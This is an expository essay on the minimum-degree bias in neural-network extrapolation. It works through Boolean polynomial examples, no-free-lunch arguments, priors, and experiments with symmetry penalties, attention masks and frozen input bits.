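# Minimum-degree extrapolation: a flaw or a defensible inductive prior?

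## Why training data do not settle what happens on unseen inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The examples determine the outputs only for the inputs they contain. The trained network also produces an output for any other input, but many different outputs would be compatible with the same examples. An inductive bias is whatever leads the network to produce one of these outputs rather than another.

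Minimum-degree extrapolation is one such bias. When several functions fit the training data, some kinds of network tend to learn a function close to the one with the lowest degree when written as a polynomial. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this tendency, proves it for some simple networks and reports observing it in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It also suggests that other ways of extrapolating would often be better. Whether that is true depends on what makes an extrapolation correct.

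### Writing a function as a polynomial

The theory is simplest when each input variable is either +1 or −1, standing for true and false, or for two candidates in an election. With three voters x1, x2 and x3, the majority function outputs +1 if at least two votes are +1, and −1 otherwise. As a polynomial it is

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2.

For the votes +1, +1, −1, the sum is 1 and the product is −1, so the formula correctly gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The polynomial needs no squares or higher powers, because x² = 1 for both values of x. It is a sum of terms, each a number times a product of distinct inputs. O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one polynomial of this form.

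The degree of a function is the largest number of input variables multiplied together in any term. Majority has degree 3. The degree-profile is a finer measure that lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. For majority, the sums are 1/4 (degree 3), 0 (degree 2), 3/4 (degree 1) and 0 (the constant). The larger of two profiles is the one with the larger sum at the first entry where they differ. A function with a sum of 0.01 at degree 3 therefore has a larger profile than one with a sum of 50 at degree 2 and nothing above it.

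### Seen and unseen regions

A cold store might have two temperature sensors and an alarm. Let x1 be +1 when sensor 1 reads too warm and −1 otherwise, and define x2 the same way for sensor 2. In the training data, the sensors always agree. The alarm sounds (+1) when both read too warm and stays silent (−1) when neither does.

The seen region is the set of inputs that can occur in training, here (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The unseen region contains the other inputs, here the two on which the sensors disagree. An interpolator is any function, such as (x1 + x2)/2, that gives the right output on every input in the seen region.

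The expressions x1 − x2 and 1 − x1x2 are both zero whenever the sensors agree, as they do throughout the seen region. Adding any multiple of either expression to an interpolator therefore produces another interpolator with the same training outputs.

| Interpolator | Added to (x1 + x2)/2 | Output when the sensors disagree | Squared weight at degrees 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2)/2 | nothing | 0 | 0, 1/2, 0 |
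| x1 | (x1 − x2)/2 | follows sensor 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| x2 | −(x1 − x2)/2 | follows sensor 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (x1 + x2 + 1 − x1x2)/2 | (1 − x1x2)/2 | alarm | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| (x1 + x2 − 1 + x1x2)/2 | −(1 − x1x2)/2 | silence | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

More training data of the same sort would not help, because the training set already contains the whole seen region and the five functions still differ outside it. Abbe and colleagues study this case, where the learner has seen everything on one part of the input space and nothing on the rest. For any unseen region, there are functions that equal zero on every seen input but not on every unseen one. Any of these can be multiplied by any other function and added to a solution without changing its fit to the training data.

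The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest degree-profile. In the example it is (x1 + x2)/2, the average of x1 and x2, shown in the top row. Degree alone would not single it out, since x1 and x2 also have degree 1. The degree-profile always does, as Abbe and colleagues explain, because if two different interpolators had the same profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a smaller profile.

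The polynomial outputs 0 when the sensors disagree, which means neither alarm nor silence. A polynomial that equals ±1 on the seen inputs can take other values on unseen ones, so anyone who needs a decision has to add a rule for converting its output into one.

### Why training can favour low degree

The clearest explanation comes from random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer where training adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes a fixed random function of the d inputs. The number of possible products of k inputs grows like d^k, and their squared weights in a typical hidden unit have a limited total, so each squared weight is of order 1/d^k. Building a degree-k term of a given size from such units therefore requires output weights whose squares sum to order d^k. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of a hundred for a degree-1 term and a million for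 a degree-3 term. Among the output weights that fit the training data exactly, gradient descent started from zero reaches those with the smallest sum of squares. It therefore drops a high-degree term wherever terms that require smaller weights give the same values on the seen region. Abbe and colleagues prove that, for a function of a fixed number of the inputs, the result approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as the network gets wider and d grows.

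The proof requires certain kinds of hidden unit. If each unit squares its input, the preference for degree-1 terms over degree-2 terms disappears. With the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, a weaker form of the preference remains. Abbe and colleagues' evidence for Transformers is only experimental, as Lintilhac (2026) also points out in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised Transformers have a related bias towards functions of low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input flips, and reports experiments in which this bias persists after training.

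The minimum-degree bias is a tendency of trained models to end up near the minimum-degree interpolator, and its strength varies. Some networks show leakage, meaning they keep part of a higher-degree term even though a lower-degree term would fit the data equally well.

### Short descriptions and unchanged rules

Simplicity can be measured by degree, or by description length, which is the length of the shortest program or code for a function in a stated language. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the data. In the basic version in Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, this is the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. For points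 scattered around a curve, a straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to record, while a polynomial through every point leaves no errors but has many coefficients. The smallest total usually comes from a polynomial of intermediate degree.

Interpolators make no errors on the seen region, so L(D|H) is the same for all of them and only L(H) distinguishes them. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that for a close relative of MDL, the choice depends entirely on the code used for the hypotheses when the data are free of noise. Grünwald adds that with small samples, the hypothesis chosen may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language.

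A preference for low degree can conflict with a preference for short descriptions. The product of fifteen inputs has degree 15, yet "multiply everything together" fully describes it. If the weights in a weighted sum of fifteen inputs follow no pattern, a description has to list all fifteen weights, even though the sum has degree 1.

Rule-based extrapolation, which people do constantly, means taking a compact rule that fits the seen region and applying it unchanged to the unseen region. In the alarm example, "sound if either sensor reads too warm" and "follow sensor 1" are both compact rules that fit. They give different answers when only sensor 2 reads too warm, so choosing between them requires an argument beyond compactness.

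### Every guess ties on average

If the alarm must either sound or stay silent, there are four ways to complete the training data, shown in the lower four rows of the table. Any one of them, used as a guess, is right about both unseen inputs if it is the true completion, right about one input in two of the other cases, and wrong about both in the last. Averaged over the four cases, every guess gets half of the unseen inputs wrong.

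Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, do the same count for bowls of oats with three yes-or-no attributes. If a learner has tasted six of the eight possible kinds, four labellings of the other two remain, and every classifier has an average error of 1/2 over those four. The average is the same for any number m of unseen inputs, because for each input, half of the 2^m possible labellings contradict the learner's guess.

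The tie holds when one counts errors, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it can fail for other measures. Squared error, which Abbe and colleagues use in training, is one of them. A definite guess of +1 or −1 is off by 0 or by 2, so its squared error averages 2. An output of 0 is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. The minimum-degree interpolator outputs 0 for the alarm and therefore has a lower average squared error than any definite guess. In other problems, however, it makes definite guesses on unseen inputs.

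The tie depends on weighting all labellings equally, which is a drastic assumption. Lattimore and Hutter observe that, under this assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that nobody has justified it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length have a description k or more bits shorter than the string. Fewer than one in 500,000 can therefore be shortened by even 20 bits. This means the equal-weight average is taken almost entirely over labellings with no pattern, whereas the labels of the real datasets they tested compress well.

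Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker result that still holds: for any learner that works from data alone, there are situations in which it does badly and another such learner does well. Every such learner needs an inductive bias, so minimum-degree extrapolation cannot be flawed merely because it has one.

### Three standards of correctness

People who call an extrapolation right or wrong may be applying any of three standards.

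One standard counts an extrapolation as correct if it agrees with the function the designer intended. Most experiments on the subject use this standard, because the experimenter picks the target. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls the target the "correct" rule and the minimum-degree interpolator a failure. On the simplest of its tasks, an ordinary Transformer scored 100% on seen inputs and 0% on unseen ones. With an added mask that steered the network towards the right interactions between inputs, it scored 100% on both. The paper concedes that this is "in effect an oracle assumption", since someone has to know the structure of the answer to build the mask. Similarly, if the cold store's owner wanted an alarm whenever either sensor reads too warm, she can fairly complain about a system that stays undecided, but nothing in the training data showed that she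 wanted this rule.

A prior is a weighting of possible functions before the data are seen. Given a prior, the best extrapolation can be calculated. Lattimore and Hutter take a prior that gives more weight to functions with short programs, and prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below 1/2. They call the result "extremely weak", and show that a preference for short programs can help very little when the training data are badly chosen. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, the true label is the first bit, and training covers only the eight strings that begin with 0. The shortest program that fits will probably output 0 everywhere, which is wrong on all eight unseen strings. The minimum-degree interpolator is the best guess under a prior in which the expected size of a term falls steeply with its degree.

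The next question is which prior resembles the world. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data mostly have low complexity and that neural networks share this preference. There is also evidence for low degree. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured "effective degree", which is roughly how sharply a network's output bends along straight lines between data points. Across 27 training settings for one type of image classifier, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, so a lower degree tended to accompany a smaller gap. However, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result does not show what happens in an unseen region. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for optimism. If a few hidden variables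 generate the data, the degree of the minimum-degree solution does not grow with the number of observed inputs.

One can also judge an extrapolation by a general norm, such as that it should be simple or should treat interchangeable inputs alike, whatever the target is. But such norms conflict. Symmetry between the two sensors rules out "follow sensor 1", which is about as short as a rule for the alarm can be. Three rows of the table satisfy symmetry, and low degree then picks the undecided one. If the norm is meant to help get answers right, it is a claim about priors and needs the same kind of evidence. Someone may also value symmetry for its own sake, for instance because equal treatment matters in a voting rule, and then accuracy is irrelevant.

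### What Abbe and colleagues propose

Abbe and colleagues write that "all bets are off" on unseen inputs unless the learner has some incentive to extrapolate well. In their closing remarks, they describe the minimum-degree bias as a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, with degree-profile as the measure of simplicity. But they say it "might not be a desirable form of razor" for various reasoning tasks, and that razors promoting symmetry, compositionality (building complex functions out of reusable parts) or, more generally, minimum description length "may often be more suitable". They call correcting the bias the natural next step.

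Abbe and colleagues tested one correction on a target with fifteen variables arranged in a circle. The target was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring variables, and no training example had the first three variables all at −1. A plain Transformer failed to learn the product of those three. When they added a penalty for giving different outputs on an input and a randomly shuffled copy of it, the network recovered most of the missing product, and its average error fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

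That is a large improvement by the standard of the intended function, but it is weaker support for symmetry as a general razor, because the experimenters knew that their target had a symmetry before they chose the penalty. The penalty did not match that symmetry exactly, since rotating the circle leaves the target unchanged but an arbitrary shuffle does not. They also did not compare results across many targets, some symmetric and some not, which they would need to do to support a claim about "often". Their preference for description length has a further problem, since the shortest description depends on the language used.

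## Logical rules with one combination of inputs missing

Several of Abbe and colleagues' test problems leave out a single combination of two or three inputs. The smallest problems have few enough possible completions that one can list them all and check which has the lowest degree-profile and which has the shortest description. In two of the problems below, the answer the experimenters wanted has neither the lowest degree-profile nor the shortest description.

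### The product of two inputs

Take the target x1x2, which is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Training covers every combination except (−1, −1). At least one input is therefore +1 in every training example, so (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0 throughout the seen region. Multiplying this out gives 1 − x1 − x2 + x1x2 = 0, or

x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1.

The right-hand side has degree 1 and is the minimum-degree interpolator. On the missing combination it outputs −3, while the target outputs +1.

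The −3 comes from adding the two inputs' separate effects. In the training data, changing either input from +1 to −1 lowers the output by 2. A function of degree 1 has no term that combines the inputs, so changing both lowers the output by 4, from +1 to −3.

Nobody who knows that the labels are ±1 should predict −3. If the true label is +1, the squared error is 16 for −3 and 4 for −1. If the true label is −1, the squared errors are 4 and 0. Since −1 is the better prediction either way, no prior over ±1 labels makes −3 the best guess. This is a fault in the minimum-degree interpolator whichever function the designer intended. It is easy to repair by raising outputs below −1 to −1 and lowering outputs above +1 to +1.

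With that repair, the function outputs −1 on the missing combination and equals (x1 + x2 + x1x2 − 1)/2. If +1 stands for true, this is logical AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. The only other completion with legal labels is the target, which is true whenever the inputs are equal.

| Function | Output at (−1, −1) | Squared weight at degrees 2, 1, 0 | Gates in a logic circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
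| x1 + x2 − 1 | −3 | 0, 2, 1 | not a logical function |
| AND | −1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 |
| x1x2 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |

AND has the smaller degree-profile of the two legal completions, because its squared weight at degree 2 is 1/4 and that of x1x2 is 1. It also has the smaller circuit. The last column counts two-input AND and OR gates but not negations, so AND needs one gate and x1x2 needs three, for instance (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND NOT x2). If +1 stands for false instead, the two completions become OR and "exactly one of the two", which still need one and three gates.

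A preference for small circuits, like the preference for low degree, would therefore miss the intended answer. Whether the target has a shorter description than AND depends on the language used. If a description is a list of polynomial terms, the target x1x2 is simpler because it needs one term and AND needs four. If the language has built-in operations for multiplication and for taking the minimum, x1 · x2 and min(x1, x2) are equally short.

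One could choose the language by asking what the network computes easily. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) does this with RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to steps that a Transformer readily learns. One of its experiments uses the AND of twenty inputs. In half of the training examples all twenty were true, and in the other half exactly one of the first fifteen was false. The last five were always true. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores inputs that never vary, so it would output "true" when the only false input is among the last five. The trained Transformer output "false" in those cases and reached 100% accuracy. A one-line RASP-L program does the same by searching the whole list for a false input, and making it ignore the last five would complicate the program.

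In this experiment, description length in a suitable language predicted the network's behaviour, but degree did not. Abbe and colleagues reply that the experiment is a boundary case because every input affects the target. In their own experiments with other targets, the minimum-degree bias took over once they added enough inputs that had no effect on the answer.

### How rats and people complete the pattern

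Psychologists have given animals and people the same kind of problem. In *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (2015), Maes, De Filippo and colleagues first trained 24 rats on two complete patterns of sounds and lights. Pressing a lever brought water during stimulus A or stimulus B alone, but not when the two came together. It brought water when C and D came together, but not during either alone. Both patterns follow a rule of opposites, in which a pair has the opposite outcome to its members.

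Half of the rats then learned that E and F each brought water, without ever encountering the two together. If +1 stands for "stimulus absent" and "no water", and −1 for "stimulus present" and "water", these trials are the training data for x1x2. For the other half, neither E nor F brought water. When E and F first appeared together, the first group pressed the lever much more than the second. None of the 24 rats followed the rule of opposites, whereas 26 of the 48 people in a similar experiment did.

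*Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations* (Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment with fruit drinks that supposedly made people happy or sad. On the combinations missing from training, 37 of the 60 participants followed the rule more than half the time. Only eight followed it every time, and four never did.

All these learners had already seen complete patterns of the same kind, which are evidence for the rule of opposites, and people still disagreed. A network trained on x1x2 alone, with only the three training cases, has no such evidence. Both completions are common in everyday life. Two switches for one staircase lamp behave like the product, since flipping both leaves the lamp as it was. The other completion describes a doorbell with two buttons, which still rings when both are pressed.

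### A majority of three voters

In the second problem, the target is the majority of three votes, and voters 1 and 2 are never both against (−1) in the training data. As before, x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1 on the seen region. Substituting this into the majority polynomial removes its degree-3 term and gives the minimum-degree interpolator:

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2.

When voters 1 and 2 are both against, the interpolator equals 2x3 − 1, which is +1 if voter 3 is in favour and −3 if voter 3 is against. After rounding to a legal label, the output matches voter 3's vote. The true majority is −1 in both cases, so the rounded interpolator is correct only when voter 3 is against.

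The rounded interpolator is a reasonable voting rule in which a motion passes if voters 1 and 2 both support it, or if voter 3 does. A company would have this rule if voter 3 owned half the shares, the other two owned a quarter each, and half the shares were enough to pass a motion. The rule agrees with majority on all six combinations of votes in the seen region.

Each of the two missing votes can take either label, so there are four legal completions. The shareholder rule has the smallest degree-profile of the four, with a squared weight of 1/16 at degree 3, compared with 1/4 for majority. Its circuit, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, has two gates, while the usual circuit for majority, (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2)), has four. As with the two-input product, the intended function is not the simplest by either measure.

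Symmetry is a better guide to the missing votes. Majority satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so if every voter changes sides, the result changes too. The missing votes are (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). Their reversals, (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1), are in the seen region and both pass. Under the symmetry, both missing votes must therefore fail, which leaves majority as the only possible completion. Abbe and colleagues mention that a network with this symmetry built in could handle missing data like this.

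The training data do not establish that the symmetry holds. The eight possible votes form four pairs of opposites. The seen region contains both votes in two of these pairs, and the two votes in each pair have opposite results, as the symmetry requires. Each of the other two pairs is missing one vote, so the data cannot test the symmetry in the cases where it would determine the answer. The shareholder rule satisfies the symmetry on the two complete pairs just as majority does.

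Someone could know the symmetry from another source, such as a constitution that treats a motion and its negation alike. It must be the right symmetry, because similar ones settle fewer cases. If they know only that the three voters count equally, they can infer that (−1, −1, +1) fails, because (+1, −1, −1) is in the data and fails. But rearranging the voters in a unanimous vote against the motion doesn't produce any vote in the data, so that case remains open. Settling it requires a further assumption, for example that losing a supporter can never help a motion to pass.

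### A sum of fifteen products

The third problem is the circular target on which Abbe and colleagues tried their symmetry penalty: x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 + … + x15x1x2. The pattern x1 = x2 = x3 = −1 never occurs in training, so (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3) = 0 on the seen region. The first product can therefore give way to terms of lower degree:

x1x2x3 = x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1.

On the missing pattern, the right-hand side is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, while the product is −1. The other fourteen terms stay the same, so the minimum-degree interpolator is off by 8 whenever the pattern occurs, giving a squared error of 64. The pattern occurs in one input out of eight, so the average squared error over all inputs is 8.

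Abbe and colleagues calculated the coefficient of each term in the trained network's function, which is the average, over all inputs, of the network's output multiplied by the term. They ran each experiment ten times. In the Transformer and the random-feature model, the coefficient was close to zero for x1x2x3 and for x1x2 in the two-input problem, to which they had added thirteen irrelevant inputs. The random-feature model showed slight leakage, which they attribute to the small number of inputs. An ordinary multi-layer network and a two-layer network with a different scaling of its weights showed more leakage.

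The plain Transformer's average error of 8.14 is very close to the 8 that the minimum-degree interpolator would give. With the symmetry penalty, the error was 0.95. If all of that error came from the missing pattern, the network's value for the first product would typically be off by about 2.8 instead of 8. That would put it near 1.8, which is much closer to the correct value of −1 than 7 is, but still has the wrong sign.

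The penalty worked surprisingly well, given that it encourages a symmetry the target lacks. The penalty is the average of (f(x) − f(π(x)))², where π shuffles the inputs at random. It is zero only if the output depends on nothing but the number of inputs equal to −1. Such a function would give the same coefficient to all 455 products of three inputs, whereas the target gives a coefficient of 1 to fifteen of them and 0 to the rest.

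Writing the penalty in terms of coefficients explains the result. It equals

2 × Σ_k [ (sum of squared coefficients at degree k) − (sum of coefficients at degree k)² / (number of possible terms of degree k) ].

For the target, this is 2 × (15 − 15²/455), or about 29.0. For the minimum-degree interpolator, it is about 37.8. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first part of the formula, which measures the function's total squared weight. Replacing x1x2x3 swaps one coefficient of size 1 for six others of the same size and a constant, which does not affect the result.

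The penalty therefore helped mainly by discouraging the network from spreading weight over many terms. It would have favoured x1x2x3 almost as strongly if the other fourteen products had been scattered at random, leaving the target with no symmetry. The experiment shows that a penalty can counteract the minimum-degree bias, but it provides little evidence about whether symmetry is a good guide. A penalty for changes under rotation would have tested this more directly, since rotation leaves the target unchanged.

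### Attention masks built for the task

Ma and colleagues (August 2026) changed the network's architecture instead of adding a penalty. In their Transformers, each input variable is a separate token, and attention layers pass information between tokens. For each pair of tokens, a layer computes a score that determines how much one token draws on the other. Ma and colleagues added a mask to these scores, with values set close to zero for pairs that should interact and far below zero for all other pairs. For the target x1x2, only the first two inputs were free to interact. Training could adjust the mask but changed it little.

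The table shows accuracy on the unseen region for these logical targets, averaged over five runs of each experiment. The two middle columns are for two methods that set the same attention pattern only at the start of training.

| Target | Plain Transformer | Starting pattern, method 1 | Starting pattern, method 2 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 60% | 64% | 70% | 100% |
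| Circular sum | 4% | 59% | 0.2% | 99% |

The two starting-pattern methods set the initial values of the ordinary weights that produce the scores. For the two-input product, the resulting attention pattern was at first very slightly closer to the desired one than the mask's was. Training then changed this pattern drastically, and the trained network got the missing combination wrong in every run. The only partial success was on the circular sum, where the first method averaged 59% but varied very widely between runs.

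In other controls, masks filled with random numbers or zeros left accuracy on the two-input product at 0%, so the extra adjustable numbers did not explain the improvement. A mask of the right shape also failed when it was weak. At the strength Ma and colleagues call 5, the mask reduces the weight of a blocked pair by a factor of about 150 relative to an open pair with the same score, and accuracy was still 0%. At strength 10, the factor is about 22,000, and accuracy averaged 59%. At strength 20, the factor is nearly 500 million, and all five runs succeeded.

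The plain Transformer's 0% accuracy shows only that its output had the wrong sign for x1x2 in every run, and taken alone it makes the network look closer to the minimum-degree interpolator than it was. On the two-input product, the interpolator's squared error is 16 on the missing combination and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 4. Ma and colleagues report an average of 1.41 for the plain Transformer. If their test inputs covered the four combinations equally, the network's output on the missing one was typically about −1.4. That is much closer to AND's −1 than to the interpolator's −3, which implies considerable leakage.

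The mask did not always fully correct the network. In another test, the target was x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x3x1, and the network trained only on inputs where x1x2x3 = 1. On those inputs x1x2 equals x3, and the other two products also reduce to single inputs, so the minimum-degree interpolator has degree 1. On the unseen half of the inputs, this interpolator gives exactly the negative of the true output. The mask lowered the squared error on that half from 15.0 to 5.4.

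### What a successful repair proves

Suppose the intended function in the two-input problem had been AND instead of x1x2. The training set would have been identical, so the same training runs would have produced the same networks. If accuracy were judged by the sign of the output, the plain Transformer would have scored 100% on the missing combination and the masked Transformer 0%.

Ma and colleagues designed the mask for x1x2, but a designer who followed their stated principle would have built the same mask for AND and got the wrong answer. The principle is that a mask should allow only the interactions needed for the task. For x1x2 they let the first two inputs interact, and the same two inputs have to interact to compute AND.

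The symmetry penalty has the same weakness. If the intended function had been the minimum-degree version of the circular sum, the plain Transformer's error would have been near zero. The penalty would have raised it to roughly 3.4, again assuming all of the network's remaining error fell on the missing pattern.

The mask for majority contained even more information about the answer. Ma and colleagues knew that the minimum-degree interpolator relies on products of two inputs, so they blocked interactions between different inputs to keep the network from learning it. Their success shows that the block worked, but it gives no independent reason to think that majority was the better conclusion to draw from the data.

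These experiments show that the minimum-degree bias can be changed, and that it produces the wrong function for someone who wants x1x2 or majority. This is a practical problem if that person cannot supply the missing examples. But the experiments do not show that a learner with the same training data and no other knowledge should have concluded x1x2 or majority.

The case against a plain Transformer is stronger for arithmetic, where the correct answers are not in dispute. Ma and colleagues also trained networks to add and multiply three-digit numbers, using masks that linked the relevant digits. When they trained on 0.4% of all possible additions and tested on the rest, the mask raised the share of completely correct answers from 1% to 60%. For multiplication, with 3% of the examples, it raised the share from 7% to 78%. The plain network's bias is clearly a poor fit for arithmetic when examples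 are scarce, but Ma and colleagues did not measure whether a preference for low degree caused its poor results.

To show that the bias is wrong more generally, one would have to choose a repair first and then test it on many targets not used to choose it. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test. A Transformer normally transforms its internal values through fixed curves. They made these curves adjustable and tuned them on a single task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch on that task and on others. Their eight artificial tasks included copying a sequence, adding numbers and checking whether brackets balance.

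The tuned networks often did far better than a standard Transformer on the task they were tuned for. On addition, for example, they learned two to three times faster. Few of the gains carried over to other tasks, and most that did were between similar tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many tuned networks did worse than the standard one on other tasks. On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better. Teney and colleagues did not measure degree, so their results bear only indirectly on the minimum-degree bias. Still, given these results, it is risky to assume that a repair that works for one logical rule would also help with another. Teney and colleagues leave open whether tuning on several tasks at once would avoid the losses.

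Their copying experiment also shows that the information for a repair can come from examples longer than those used to train the weights. A standard Transformer trained on sequences of up to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones. Teney and colleagues started from a variant that copes somewhat better with length and trained its weights on the same short sequences. They then tuned its curves on sequences of up to 15 symbols, which provided evidence about how copying should continue past 10. New networks with the tuned curves were more accurate on sequences of 16 to 20 symbols.

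## An input that never changes during training

In the problems above, one combination of inputs was missing from the training data. There can also be a gap because a single input, called a frozen bit, has the same value in all the training data.

Suppose a bakery records how much each loaf warms up during half an hour in the oven. The inputs are the size of the loaf, the type of tin, whether the oven was on and whether the kitchen radio was on. The oven and the radio were on for every loaf, so their columns are identical and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Anyone who has baked bread still expects the loaf to warm up with the radio off but not with the oven off.

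### Replacing the frozen bit with a constant

Let x1 be the frozen bit, which is always +1 in training. The unseen region is the half of all inputs where x1 = −1. On the seen region, removing x1 from a term doesn't change its value. For example, Abbe and colleagues consider the target x1x2 + x1x3x4, which equals x2 + x3x4 when x1 = 1. The second expression is the minimum-degree interpolator. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proves that the minimum-degree interpolator never depends on an input that stays constant in training. In the bakery example, it therefore predicts that a loaf warms by the same amount whether the oven is on or off.

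The resulting error can be calculated by writing the target as g + x1h, where g and h are polynomials in the other inputs. In training, x1 is always 1, so the target equals g + h, and the interpolator outputs g + h everywhere. When x1 flips to −1, the target becomes g − h, so the interpolator is off by 2h. Its average squared error on the unseen region is therefore four times the average of h². The average of h² is the influence of x1, which equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms containing x1. For a target that outputs only ±1, the influence is also the probability that flipping x1 changes the output when the other inputs are random. Abbe and colleagues derive the factor of four for linear networks, but the calculation holds for any target.

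If the target is the majority of three votes and voter 1 is always in favour during training, the minimum-degree interpolator is (1 + x2 + x3 − x2x3)/2, which passes a motion if either of the other two voters supports it. When voter 1 is against, a majority needs both of them. The two rules disagree on half of the unseen inputs, so voter 1's influence is 1/2 and the mean squared error on unseen inputs is 2. A constant output of 0 would have an error of 1. For ±1 targets, the minimum-degree interpolator beats that constant only if flipping the frozen bit changes the target's output less than a quarter of the time.

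### A prior under which ignoring the bit is right

Suppose a product of k inputs that excludes x1 has coefficient a in the target, and the same product multiplied by x1, which has degree k + 1, has coefficient b. The training data determine only the sum s = a + b, so every way of splitting s between a and b fits the data equally well.

Now suppose that, before anyone sees the data, each coefficient has an independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior with mean 0. The variance, which measures how large a coefficient is likely to be, depends only on the degree, so it is v(k) for a and v(k+1) for b. The most probable split is the one that minimises

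a²/v(k) + b²/v(k+1), subject to a + b = s.

At the minimum, a/v(k) = b/v(k+1), which gives

b = s × v(k+1) / (v(k) + v(k+1)).

With Gaussian priors, the most probable value is also the mean, so this estimate minimizes expected squared error. When the frozen bit flips, the best prediction for this pair of terms is (a − b) times the product.

If v(k) = d^(−k), where d is the number of inputs, the share of the higher-degree term is 1/(d + 1). With fifteen inputs that share is 1/16, and the best prediction after the flip is 0.875s, which is close to the s that the minimum-degree interpolator predicts. If all degrees have the same variance, each of the two terms gets half of s, and the best prediction after the flip is 0.

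The table gives the expected squared error after a flip, as a multiple of the target's average squared size.

| Prior, with 15 inputs | Best estimate | Ignoring the bit | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance d^(−k) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal variances | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the falling variances, ignoring the bit costs very little. Under equal variances, it doubles the error.

Ignoring the bit is exactly optimal only if v(k+1) is negligible compared with v(k), which means believing that the frozen input hardly matters, either alone or in combination with other inputs. With variance d^(−k), the terms containing any particular input have an expected share of 1/(d + 1) of the target's total squared weight. Interactions can still matter overall. With fifteen inputs, the 105 pairwise products together have almost half the expected squared weight of the fifteen single inputs, but that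 weight is spread over so many products that little of it is likely to involve any one input.

In Abbe and colleagues' proof for very wide random-feature models, the trained network is the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, each divided by the average squared size of that term in a random hidden unit. This is the expression minimised above, with those averages as the variances, so the network's output is the best estimate under a Gaussian prior with those variances. For suitable hidden units, the variances are of order d^(−k). Whether the network's extrapolation is a mistake depends on whether that prior is reasonable for the problem.

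The prior depends on the type of hidden unit. With ReLU units, terms of degree 3 and degree 4 have variances of the same order, so the formula predicts that the weight is split between them. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6, with x1 frozen. The ReLU network replaced x1x2x3 with x2x3, as the minimum-degree interpolator does, but it gave equal coefficients to x4x5x6 and x1x4x5x6, which cancel when x1 flips. A network whose units computed (z + 1)^6 from their input z dropped both terms containing x1.

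### Radios, ovens and gear levers

The share of the higher-degree terms has a simple meaning for familiar devices.

| Input that never changed in training | Share of the terms containing it | Output after it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen radio, always on | 0 | The same |
| Oven, always on | 1/2 | 0 |
| Car's gear lever, always in "drive" | 1 | Reversed, if the lever moves to "reverse" |

Ignoring the frozen bit is reasonable for the radio but not for the oven, because a loaf in a cold oven does not warm up. An even split between the terms with and without the oven bit correctly gives 0. The training records are the same for the oven and the radio, so the reason to treat them differently has to come from other knowledge.

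The reason an input never varied is part of that knowledge. The bakery has no records of loaves in a cold oven because putting loaves in one would be pointless. People often hold something constant because changing it would spoil the result, and such inputs are more likely than average to matter. A prior that depends only on degree cannot take this into account.

Frozen bits also occur where there is no obvious switch. In Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, every emerald examined so far was examined before a certain date. Similarly, a language model may train only on examples that share one instruction or format.

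### Other reasons why networks ignore a frozen bit

How a network treats a frozen bit also depends on the bit's encoding. If the bit is always 1, its weights act like an offset, a constant that the network adds to a sum. The network can then produce the same constant in several ways, and the course of training determines how much of it comes from the frozen bit.

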